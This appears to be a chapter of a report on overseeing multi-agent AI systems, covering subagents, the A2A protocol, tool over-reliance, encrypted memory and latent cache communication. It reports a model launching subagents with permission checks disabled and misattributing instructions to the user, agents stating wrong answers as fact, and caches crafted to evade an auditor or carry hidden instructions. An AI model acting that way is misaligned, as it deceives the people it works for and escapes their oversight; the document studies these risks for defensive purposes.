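| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 65.6% | 46.8% | 26.4% |
| Pi | 51.3% | 37.0% | 29.4% |
| OpenClaw | 20.0% | 19.0% | 34.1% |

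The three harnesses ran different mixes of models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 received a safer response in 61.0% of tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 7.0%. A developer who knows that four subagents ran can't assume that the main agent compared four answers.

The researchers also tried three defences, all with MiniMax M3 as the main agent. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, including how often the agent noticed a risk, but the score for final harm got slightly worse in two of the three harnesses. Certifying that the labels were genuine made final harm worse in all three. A certificate can prove which model a subagent runs on, but not what the subagent is trying to do. Making the agent check before acting improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi. In OpenCode, however, it barely changed final harm and raised the average time per task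 from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Permissions and instructions from the main agent

Subagents depend on the main agent to tell them accurately what the user wants, and they usually get their permissions from the main session. In auto mode, a subagent started in the normal way runs under the same checks as the main agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes some exceptions that the company found when monitoring its own use.

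The card's summary mentions "very rare cases of the model launching subagents with permission checks disabled". It lists them with other ways of working around restrictions and says all of these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model output, and a long task can involve hundreds.

In the detailed section, the 0.01% limit covers working around restrictions in general, and the card repeats it for two particular kinds, involving safety classifiers and faulty permission checks. A lower limit of 0.001% applies to creating, and planning to run, scripts that would start agents with their permission checks turned off. In the one example given, the model tried to start such an agent, but auto mode blocked the command. The summary's word "launching" may therefore make the behaviour sound more successful than it was.

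Both percentages are smaller per completion than they would be per task. A rate of exactly 0.001% would mean one case in every 100,000 completions. If a typical task took 500 completions and no task had more than one case, that would be one task in 200. The actual rate of cases caught by Anthropic's automated monitoring is below the limit, but cases it missed aren't counted.

The same section reports that the model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In one case, its brief to a subagent falsely attributed an instruction to the user, and auto mode blocked that command as well. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort the user's intentions when it writes to subagents, although changes to the company's safeguards and subagent instructions could also explain the difference. A subagent can't easily notice such a distortion because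 it normally hasn't seen the user's conversation.

### Coordinators that other agents can't see

In Claude Code, a subagent at least knows that another agent is directing it. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied groups whose members didn't know this. The experiment ran 365 simulations, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had an open leader, some had no leader, and some had a hidden coordinator that sent the others edited versions of the discussion, presented as automatic policy updates. Half the conditions also gave the agents long ethical instructions.

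In one task, the agents lived in a simulated facility where the demands on them became increasingly coercive, ending with an order to expel a member into the cold. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Under the long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher than groups with an open leader. The hidden coordinators used private monologue for 44% of their actions, compared with 11% for the other members.

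A simpler explanation for that last result is that the hidden coordinator's prompt told it that its statements weren't directly visible to the others, which is a good reason to say less in public. The index is also hard to interpret. It counts protective words as a sign of dissociation, while the paper's title treats the suppression of protective behaviour as a harm. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether the keywords measure what they are meant to. The comparison between the coordinator and the other members also wasn't among the preregistered hypotheses.

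In the other task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 groups that received it found at least one error, whatever their structure, and Fukui concludes that the distortion was invisible in their output. But the task was too easy to reveal a difference. The scoring also relied on keywords, and it recorded at least one hit in all 60 runs where the specification had no planted errors.

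The results probably don't generalise far, because they come from one model in 15-turn conversations, without the tools and lasting files that working agents use. Fukui suggests that coding assistants such as Claude Code resemble the hidden-coordinator groups, but a Claude Code subagent gets its task openly from the main agent and treats later messages from it as direction. A service that rewrites messages between agents without telling them would be a closer match. For that case, the experiment gives some evidence that hiding the coordinator changes how agents write in private, but no evidence that they do worse work.

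## Tools and agents run by other organisations

The shop in the payments example can read its subagent's transcript, but for the licence check it sees only the other company's reply. Any agent that uses an outside tool has a similarly limited view, to some degree, of how the work was done.

### What a tool call reveals

An agent using another organisation's tool usually has only the tool's name, the provider's description of it, the inputs the agent sent and the value that comes back. It doesn't normally receive the code that produced the value, the data behind it or the name of any model involved, and it may have no way to tell whether these have changed.

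Some outside tools are harder to check than others. A calculator always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so anyone can repeat the sum. A search engine that uses a learned model to rank results is harder to check because the same query may bring up different pages tomorrow. A tool that is itself an agent must also decide what the question means, which sources to consult and when to stop, and it may hand part of the work to yet another company.

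Different kinds of tool can return the same word in the same format. If a calculator returns "true" when asked whether one number is larger than another, that settles the question. If a licence-checking agent returns "true" when asked whether a licence allows commercial use, the answer is closer to an opinion. An agent calling a tool may not know which kind it is using, since a provider could replace a fixed lookup table with a language model and keep the tool's name and inputs the same. AI may have written the code of even a simple tool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by UK AISI on tools offered through MCP, which found that the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

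A result can also be accurate but cover less than the agent assumes. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash treated the verdict of a tool named "verify_wellness_evidence" as proof that everything was in order, although the tool doesn't assess whether the locations in the evidence are plausible. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if the other company had checked each component's licence but not those of the packages inside it.

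### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for passing work between agents, including agents that different organisations run. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version dates from March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

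In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client is the agent that requests work and the remote agent is the one that does it. The client starts by fetching the remote agent's *agent card*, a file that the provider publishes, usually at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name, description, version number, skills, and connection methods. The provider's name and a digital signature are optional, and there is no standard field for the underlying model. Ghumare describes the sample requests on a card as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

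The client then sends a *message*, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The remote agent may reply immediately with another message. For longer work, it creates a *task* with an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "failed". It can also pause the task to ask for more information or authorisation. The client can check the state periodically or, if the remote agent supports it, receive updates automatically.

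The remote agent should return its output as one or more *artefacts*, such as documents, images or tables of data. In the payments example, the shop's agent would find a card that lists licence checks, send its list of components, wait for the state to change to "completed", and receive an artefact with the finding that the licences are clear.

A task can also include a history of messages between the two agents. This history contains much less than a trace because it leaves out the remote agent's reasoning and its own tool calls. The remote agent decides which messages to keep, and under the specification, clients should not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

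### The case for opaque agents

The specification makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle. Agents cooperate based on what they declare and exchange, without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations.

Trade secrets are one reason. The licence-checking company may have spent years building its database and working out which checks to run and in what order. A client with the full trace could copy much of this. If the protocol required disclosure, the companies with the best methods would have the most reason to stay out, and potential customers would lose access to their services.

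IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* also argues that opacity helps preserve data privacy. The other company's agent may have worked on similar questions for the shop's competitors, and its memory might contain details of their unreleased products. If it never sends its working to clients, it can't leak those details that way. Asking it to remove the private parts and share the rest would be risky. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions.

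Compatibility may be the strongest argument. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, the client needs only "a stable contract for assigning work and following the result". The licence-checking company can change its model, fix a bug or add an internal tool without making clients rewrite their software. Businesses that use different frameworks can also work together without first agreeing on how to represent an agent's memory or plans.

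These reasons justify letting agents keep their internal workings private by default, but an agent can still disclose the evidence for a particular answer. Under A2A, the remote agent could attach to its artefact the licence texts it read, and the two companies could agree on an extension that requires it to do so every time.

### What the client can't establish

The shop can't tell from A2A alone which model did the check, or whether it was the same one as last month. The card has a version number for the agent as a whole, but the provider decides when to change it. The shop also can't tell which licence texts, if any, the agent read, or whether it passed the question to a third company. The state "completed" means that the remote agent reports success.

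Signed agent cards, introduced in version 1.0, can help establish identity. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent does what the card describes. Signed records of the work itself, which an agent card doesn't provide, would give the shop more evidence.

An A2A client can't send further messages to a finished task and can only start a new task that refers to the old one. A shop that hires a law firm, by contrast, can usually find out who did the work and ask them about it later.

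### When the reasons lie in several companies' logs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts systems of agents by the rules that bind them. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may accept a shared set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. According to the framework, a company can misjudge which situation it is in, for example because a supplier who used to answer questions in person may now have an agent doing it.

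One of the framework's risk factors is "distributed multi-agent state", in which a task's reasoning is scattered across several agents' contexts. When this happens inside one company, the company can collect and join its own logs. Between companies, it combines with another risk factor, "cross-organisational opacity". Each company's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so nobody can assemble the records needed to reconstruct what happened. The framework's term for this failure is a "broken attribution chain".

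Suppose the licence check comes back clear, but the shop later discovers that version 4 of one component forbids commercial use. The shop's agent had sent a list of component names without version numbers. The other company's agent looked up the newest version in a third company's database, which didn't yet include version 4.

| Company | What its log shows | What its log doesn't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
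| The shop | The list it sent and the reply "clear" | That the other agent had to guess the version |
| The licence-checking company | A lookup of the newest version listed, with a licence that allows commercial use | That the shop was installing version 4 |
| The database company | A request for the component and the record for version 3 | What the answer was for |

An investigator couldn't explain the mistake from any one log, but could explain it in a few minutes with all three. They might still struggle to name a culprit. The framework distinguishes three reasons attribution can fail: records are missing, the mistake is hard to find, or several individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Better records solve the first two problems but not the third, where there may be no single decisive step to identify.

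The companies might also mean different things by "clear". The shop might take it to mean that it can use the components in a commercial product, while the other company means that none of the licences conflict with each other. According to the framework, a fixed message format doesn't prevent this "semantic divergence", because two companies can give the same field different meanings.

The framework doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its consultations with industry found that, in mid-2026, organisations rarely set out to build systems of connected agents, though coding tools were one exception. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that A2A is already in production in financial services, supply chains and other sectors. Both may be right, since a protocol can be in use in many industries even if most companies haven't adopted it.

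### Do agents question what tools return?

An agent that cannot see how a tool produced a result could still notice that the result looks wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models on this. The models had a web search, a subagent that summarised documents, or a program that ran code. The researchers changed only the part of each tool's real output that was relevant to the answer. For example, a search for the German chancellor might return the name of a former one.

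The study measured the adoption rate, which is how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. An agent often uses a tool because it doesn't know the answer, so the study also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Plausible change to its output | Adoption rate | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
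| Web search | A wrong answer that is easy to confuse with the right one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent | A false main claim in a document summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | A number up to twice or down to half its true size, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents sometimes accepted even much cruder errors. When the search results gave an answer unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. When the code runner's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to about 100, agents adopted them 24.5% of the time.

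The subagent figure may understate the problem, because an agent can avoid repeating a false claim by leaving it out of its summary. In a separate test, agents answered a question about a long document using a subagent's report that contained a false claim. They adopted the claim 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without the subagent. The licence check is more like this test, since the main agent asks a question and passes on the answer.

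The search figure probably exaggerates the problem. Yang and colleagues fixed the false answer to each question in advance, so an agent that searched again would tend to find the same mistake, whereas on the real web it would more often find conflicting sources. Trusting a search over memory also makes sense when facts change quickly, but the override rate was above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

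More capable models did somewhat better. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which were tested on some of the search questions, adopted about half of the plausible false answers and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

Agents sometimes noticed the problem and continued anyway. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false number from the code runner, and in most of those runs their reasoning contained the correct value. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, a model that warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%. A monitor that read the reasoning might therefore have caught many errors that someone reading only the answer could not see.

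How information reaches a model can affect whether the model adopts it. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the code runner's false numbers when they received them through a tool call, compared with 1.8% when the same numbers were presented as information from the user. Yang and colleagues note that the two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools, so presentation may not explain the whole gap. There was no such difference for search results or subagent summaries.

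In the six models tested, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little with search, where adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and with the subagent, where it fell from 39.0% to 35.2%. It helped more with the code runner, where adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4%.

Errors also get through when agents have several steps in which to notice them. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults into the tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Typically, the agent had accepted the faulty data when it first arrived and built on it. *RITE* (2026), which tests agents on online shopping tasks, finds that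 agents that recognise a suspicious value don't reliably fetch it again, and those that do may fail to carry the correction through to the final answer.

Agents also do badly when a tool no longer matches its description. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on nine real APIs, with the name of one filter changed in the documentation the agents were given. A service that ignores a filter it doesn't recognise can return a normal-looking number that covers the wrong set of records. Without added protection, the agents gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time.

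In the same study, agents warned that a result had failed a consistency check tended to give a number anyway, and 70.1% of answers were still wrong. This fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed the agents to answer "cannot be determined". That permission made no difference when the agents had no evidence that something was wrong.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether agents notice when a provider changes the model behind a service. Such a change would probably be harder to detect than a renamed filter, since the documentation could still be correct and every reply could still have the right format.

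## Memory and messages in forms people cannot read

The shop can't inspect the licence check because another company holds the records. A business can also be unable to read a complete record on its own disk, either because it lacks the decryption key or because the record consists of numbers from inside a model.

### Forms of stored memory

Agents keep memory in several forms, and a person who opened the files would learn much more from some than from others.

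| Form | What the system keeps | What a person can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain-text notes | Sentences written by the agent or a developer, such as a project file | Everything |
| Retrieved summaries | Short texts about earlier work, from which a search step picks a few for each task | All the texts, but not which ones the agent received, unless the harness logs it |
| Vector memory | Lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of stored passages | The passages, if the system keeps them beside the numbers |
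| Encrypted reasoning | The model's reasoning from earlier turns, locked with the provider's key | For the deployer, only a summary, if the provider supplies one |
| Compacted history | A written summary or an encrypted item | All of the summary, or none of the encrypted item |

In vector memory, a small model converts each stored passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent needs something, the system converts its question in the same way, finds the nearest vectors, and usually puts the matching passages into the context as text. People can then read the stored passages, but it is hard to explain why the system chose some and not others. If the shop's notes include "refund test 14 sometimes passes by accident", a search for "are we ready to release?" may not find it. A developer who later reads the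 notes will see the warning and may wrongly assume that the agent saw it too.

### How OpenAI compacts a conversation

Codex replaces a long history with an encrypted item, and developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models can do the same. OpenAI's *Compaction* guide describes the steps:

1. The developer turns compaction on and sets a threshold, which is 200,000 tokens in the guide's example.
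2. The developer's program sends requests as usual, while OpenAI's server counts the tokens in the conversation.
3. When the count crosses the threshold, the server compacts the conversation partway through its response. It sends the program an encrypted compaction item, removes older material from the model's context, and lets the model carry on.
4. The program adds the item to its own copy of the conversation. It can then drop everything before the item, which the guide suggests as a way to keep later requests small and fast.
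5. The program sends the item with its next request, and the model continues from there.

A developer can also send a whole conversation to a separate service that returns a shorter version. This version contains the encrypted item and may keep some of the original messages. Developers are told to pass it on without removing anything.

OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". If the shop's agent had used this service on Monday evening, the developer would have had no one-page summary to read on Tuesday. The developer could ask the model whether it remembered the unreliable refund test, but the answer would be a self-report. Saving the full conversation before dropping anything is a better precaution because it preserves what went into the compaction, although it can't show what the model kept.

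### Who could read the encrypted item

The shop can't decrypt the item, so it would need OpenAI's help to learn anything from it. OpenAI's servers must be able to decrypt it, since the model uses it on the next turn. Policy and contract determine whether anyone at OpenAI may read it.

However, OpenAI may not have a copy to look at. According to the guide, compaction can be used with zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's data after processing it. The shop might then have the only copy of an item it can't read, and an investigator would need both the shop's file and OpenAI's key.

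Decrypting it could reveal either ordinary text, which anyone could read, or internal model states, which nobody can yet reliably interpret. The guide doesn't specify which, but its current version mentions settings that apply "while the model produces the summary", which suggests text. OpenAI also explains that automatic compaction saves the definitions of any tools the developer added during the conversation, so at least part of the item must preserve exact, structured information. Bolin's phrase "latent understanding" might refer to internal states, but it could equally be a loose description of a good summary.

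What an overseer should ask for depends on whether the item contains text or internal states. OpenAI could give deployers a readable copy of text right away, but it would first need a way to translate internal states, and someone would have to check the translation.

### When a conclusion outlives its evidence

Even readable memory can mislead. Suppose the shop's agent tries out the refund code on the payment company's practice server, finds that it works, and writes in its notes, "Refunds work with the new library." The test output is in the transcript, which the harness deletes after 30 days. Two months later the payment company changes its server. Another agent reads the note, assumes refunds still work, and skips the refund tests.

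The note was true when the agent wrote it, but it omits the date and the server, and the transcript that recorded them no longer exists. The second agent might then write its own note, "Refunds verified, safe to release." The memory would contain two notes that seem to support each other, although both rest on the same old test. A developer who corrects the first may not think to look for the second.

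Repeated compaction can have a similar effect, because a conclusion is short and useful while its qualifications are long and easy to drop. If each compaction has a 98% chance of keeping a conclusion and an 80% chance of keeping its main caveat, then after five compactions the conclusion has a 90% chance of surviving and the caveat 33%. These rates are invented, but whenever the caveat's rate is lower, the ratio between the two chances of survival grows with each round.

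A developer can search text notes for "refund" and fix every matching entry, but can't do this with an encrypted item. The developer can either discard the item, along with everything useful in it, or add a correction to the conversation, which the model may not prioritize. It is safer to store each important conclusion with its date, its conditions and a link to the saved evidence, as in a provenance record.

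### Joining one agent's cache to another's

Agents can also use latent communication, in which one agent passes internal model states directly to another instead of sending text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen such methods, which pass embeddings (the numbers that represent a model's input), hidden states (the output of one of its layers) or KV caches.

The main attraction of latent communication is speed, because the sender doesn't have to write its message one token at a time and the receiver doesn't have to process all of it again. Writing may also lose information. Liu calculates that a token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of over 40,000 bits. That comparison overstates the advantage of latent communication, since a text message can have as many tokens as it needs, and much of a hidden state's capacity may hold nothing the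 receiver can use.

To pass agent A's work to agent B, the system joins the keys and values in their KV caches at each layer of the model. In the version used by Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, B's instructions come first:

K_joined = [K_B ; K_A]

V_joined = [V_B ; V_A]

K stands for the keys, V for the values, and the semicolon for placing one set after the other. When B produces its next token, each layer computes a query Q and applies the usual attention formula to the joined cache:

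output = softmax(Q K_joinedᵀ / √d) V_joined

The layer compares the query with every key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, and d is the length of each key. The formula treats entries from A and B alike, so B continues much as if it had processed A's material itself. Each key also encodes its token's position, so Jin and colleagues renumber A's entries to follow B's. The method requires both agents to run the same model, although some other designs train an extra component to convert one model's cache for another.

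The number of values in a cache is 2 × layers × heads × values per head × tokens. The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. For a model with 32 layers, 8 heads and 128 values per head, a message of 1,000 tokens comes to

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 1,000 = 65,536,000 numbers.

At two bytes per value, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 131 megabytes, while the same tokens as English text would take up around 4 kilobytes. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) measured an average of 279 megabytes of cache per question in one system built on the small open model Qwen3-4B.

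An agent that passes a cache may also have generated text. In the description by Jin and colleagues, A's cache covers its prompt and the words it generated, so a harness could save those words. In LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), only the final agent writes text. Each earlier agent, instead of choosing words, feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, and then hands over its cache. An overseer could still read the question and each agent's instructions, but the intermediate work has no original text to recover.

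### The accuracy gains claimed for LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They compared it with a single model and with teams of agents that had the same roles but communicated in text. In one arrangement, the agents worked in sequence as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the other, specialists worked separately and a final agent combined their results.

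LatentMAS beat the single model by an average of 14.6% in the first arrangement and 13.3% in the second. Much of that advantage comes from using a team, since LatentMAS led the text-based teams by only 2.8% and 4.6%. It was also about four times as fast as the text-based teams and produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens.

Results on individual tasks were mixed. With Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the text-based team scored 89.8%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, LatentMAS gained 5.4 points on a programming test. A gain of 3.4 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition amounts to one more correct answer, because the test has only 30 problems.

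Jin and colleagues report similar benefits for their own cache-based system, which was 12.0% to 16.5% more accurate than single agents on average. When they placed an extra instruction in the middle of a long document, the receiving agent followed it 73.3% of the time with a cache and 15.6% with text. This is useful when the instruction is legitimate, but it also makes an illegitimate one more likely to work, and nobody can read the cache to find it.

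### Testing whether the message matters

A team may do better with latent communication even if the messages' contents are irrelevant, because placing any well-formed cache before the receiver's own might put the receiver in a helpful state.

In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping the caches. They ran the system on a batch of questions and gave each receiver the cache that the sender had produced for a different question. Each receiver still got a normal cache of the right size, and the batch contained the same caches as before, so any loss of accuracy must come from the mismatch between cache and question. They also tried caches filled with zeros or with random numbers of a realistic magnitude.

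The researchers first created questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender saw four made-up facts, each linking an invented name to an invented word, and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested LatentMAS and two other published systems: KVComm, which passes on only some of the model's layers, and C2C, which uses a trained component to convert the cache of one model for another. The receiver was always Qwen3-8B, and each figure below combines three runs of 500 questions.

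| System | Correct cache | Cache from another question | Cache without the needed facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly. Its score with the wrong cache was below chance because the receiver usually gave the answer that fitted the other question's facts. KVComm passed on a little, and C2C passed on nothing the test could detect. When the facts were in the prompt as ordinary text, the receivers got at least 498 out of 500 right, so the task wasn't hard.

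On standard benchmarks, by contrast, where the receiver sees the whole question, using the wrong cache made little difference. With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.68% with either the correct cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the largest difference was 1.52 points. In every combination, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect of 2.8 points or more, a margin they took from LatentMAS's claimed lead over text. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points but using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4, so nearly all of the cache's apparent value there was unrelated to the specific question.

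A similar audit from July, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), suggests the answer depends on the task. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.00 points. A message from another problem produced 8.33 of those points, and content specific to the problem accounted for the other 6.67, or 44% of the gain. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the message came from another problem. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MATH-500, and they point out that the July audit ran it with only one random seed, so the 44% is a rough figure.

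The two audits undermine the usual interpretation of the accuracy gains, but not the gains in speed. They also do not show that text would have done better, because neither was designed to compare text with forms people cannot read. Cheng and colleagues tested each system in only one published configuration, and their made-up facts are much simpler than another agent's half-finished work.

A relayed cache can carry facts with complete accuracy, so an overseer should not assume that an unreadable message contains nothing important. When the receiver already has everything it needs, a developer may be giving up a readable record only to gain speed.

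The case for latent communication is strongest when each agent holds different evidence. Brito and Baquero tested this by dividing the evidence for each question among several specialist agents. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents, the team using caches gave exactly the right answer 45.0% of the time with Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.4% for a team using text. But the specialists in the text team sent only short statements, so longer messages might have closed some of the gap.

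### Reading facts back out of a cache

Researchers can partly analyze a cache. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts the internal states in LatentMAS into text, although a fluent translation can still be wrong. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach, training a small model to answer specific questions about a cache by choosing among possible answers.

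The researchers use a reader model to check whether the cache a sender passes on agrees with a short statement the sender publishes. The auditor works out which facts would have to be true if the statement were accurate, asks the reader model about each one, and raises an alarm if the answers from the cache fit the statement poorly. The researchers tested this on 2,000 groups of artificial messages, in which some caches had been replaced by versions with one fact changed. The audit caught 93.1% of the replacements with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and 83.9% with a rate of about 1%.

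At those rates, most of the auditor's alarms would be false if replacements were rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 messages had been replaced. At the first setting, the auditor would catch about 9 of them and raise around 500 false alarms. At the second, it would catch about 8 and raise about 100 false alarms.

The method also needs someone to decide in advance what to ask. It could check the claim that all 400 tests passed against the cache, but it wouldn't reveal that the subagent had changed a setting first unless someone asked about that. When Wang and colleagues altered caches with the auditor in mind, about 70% of the attempts both changed the receiver's answer and escaped detection. The guarantee on false alarms covers only honest messages similar to those used for calibration, not messages from a sender who is trying to mislead.

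### Protecting caches from tampering

Other researchers have focused on whether a cache arrives unchanged. In the system Brito and Baquero studied, each specialist sends a coordinator its cache and a short written statement, and a verifier reads the statement but never examines the cache. One unreliable specialist could therefore reduce the coordinator's accuracy almost to zero while its own statement still looked plausible.

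Their most successful defence checks whether the cache has been changed, without interpreting its contents. The sender computes a digital fingerprint of the cache, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint together with the sender's identity, the session, the model and the written statement. The coordinator recomputes the fingerprint and rejects the cache if anything differs. In tests on recorded messages, this accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that had been changed after sending. Discarding the changed caches returned the system's accuracy to about its normal level.

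The signature on the cache, like the one on an agent card, proves only where the cache came from and that nobody has changed it. A compromised or mistaken specialist will sign a misleading cache, and the signature will be valid.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts evidence of origin inside the cache. The sending agent adds a faint pattern to some of the numbers, and only someone with the secret key can check for it. Across 1,500 handoffs in a LatentMAS team, the check detected the sender's pattern every time and never reported a match for a wrong key. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by no more than 2 points, within the range expected from chance.

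The paper also reports "100% detection" of cache tampering, but under its stated rule the tampered caches would have passed. A cache passes if the pattern scores above a threshold, and in the tampering tests the pattern did so in all 1,500 handoffs, even when the changes had reduced the team's accuracy to about 1%.

Two other results are more useful for catching problems. The researchers compared each layer's scores with those of the undamaged caches and flagged all 17 altered layers and none of the other 19. A real overseer wouldn't have the undamaged caches and would need to know the normal range of scores instead. The patterns can also reveal that an agent ignored its predecessor's work. The planner's pattern was present at the end of the chain in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 runs in which the critic discarded the planner's cache and started afresh.

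Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that their method works on the numbers, not on what they mean. It would not catch an agent that reads its input, adds a valid pattern and passes on misleading content. In the payments example, a signature or a watermark could show that the test subagent's cache reached the main agent unaltered, but the shop still would not know whether three tests had failed on the first run.

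### Protecting the private information in a cache

People can't read a cache, but a trained program can often extract private information from it. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a program could recover an agent's private input from the caches the agents shared. When four Qwen3-4B agents worked in sequence on a privacy benchmark, the program succeeded 87.1% of the time.

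LCGuard transforms each cache before the agent sends it. During training, one component tries to reconstruct the private inputs, while another learns to change the caches to make reconstruction harder but keep what the next agent needs. This reduced the attack success rate to 21.6%. Task accuracy fell from 72.0% to 71.0%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Adding random noise to the caches instead reduced the attack success rate to 33.2%, but helpfulness fell to 0.285. With a method that controlled only what the agents did and wrote, the attack success rate was 84.5%, so an agent's cache can reveal a secret that its text does not.

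These figures measure one kind of attempt to recover information, and a stronger program might recover more from the transformed caches. The training may also conflict with oversight, because it makes certain facts harder to extract, and an auditor like the one built by Wang, Zhou and colleagues works by extracting facts. If the private detail is also the one that would reveal a mistake, protecting it from outsiders could hide it from the overseer too. A business could avoid this by keeping the original text under restricted access, if the agents produced any.

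### Keeping a text channel

Hybrid designs are meant to keep the speed of latent communication while leaving a readable record. *HyLaT* (2026) trains agents to send both internal states and text in the same message. The latent part makes the exchange efficient, and the text lets the agent work with others that don't use the method. Training also encourages the latent part to carry the same meaning as the text.

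Liu thinks the field is converging on text for final answers and justifications, and internal states for intermediate messages between agents. Latent communication suits agents that work closely together, run compatible models and need to be fast. Text is better when people must supervise the work or when the agents belong to different organisations. But an overseer would often find the evidence, such as the three tests that failed at first, in the intermediate messages.

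A text channel helps only to the extent that it describes what the receiver uses. The system Brito and Baquero studied had a text channel, and their verifier approved statements that had little to do with the accompanying caches. Training the text and latent parts of a message to agree, as *HyLaT* does, should make them overlap more on ordinary messages, but it doesn't guarantee that the latent part contains nothing beyond what is in the text. To the overseer, the text in a hybrid message is another self-report from the sender.

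A developer could check how complete that text is by adapting the swap used by Cheng and colleagues, rerunning a sample of tasks with the same text but a cache from another task. If the receiver's decisions stay the same, the text was probably enough to explain them, but if they change often, the cache may carry something the text leaves out. The test works better on many tasks than on one, because the wrong cache can itself mislead the receiver, as it did with the made-up facts.

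A stricter design would let only the text influence important actions. Agents could exchange caches while they explore a problem, but before one changed a live database or released new code, a fresh agent would have to reach the same decision from the written message alone. This would lose some of the speed, and a false statement in the message could still mislead the fresh agent. But the overseer could read everything the fresh agent had been given.

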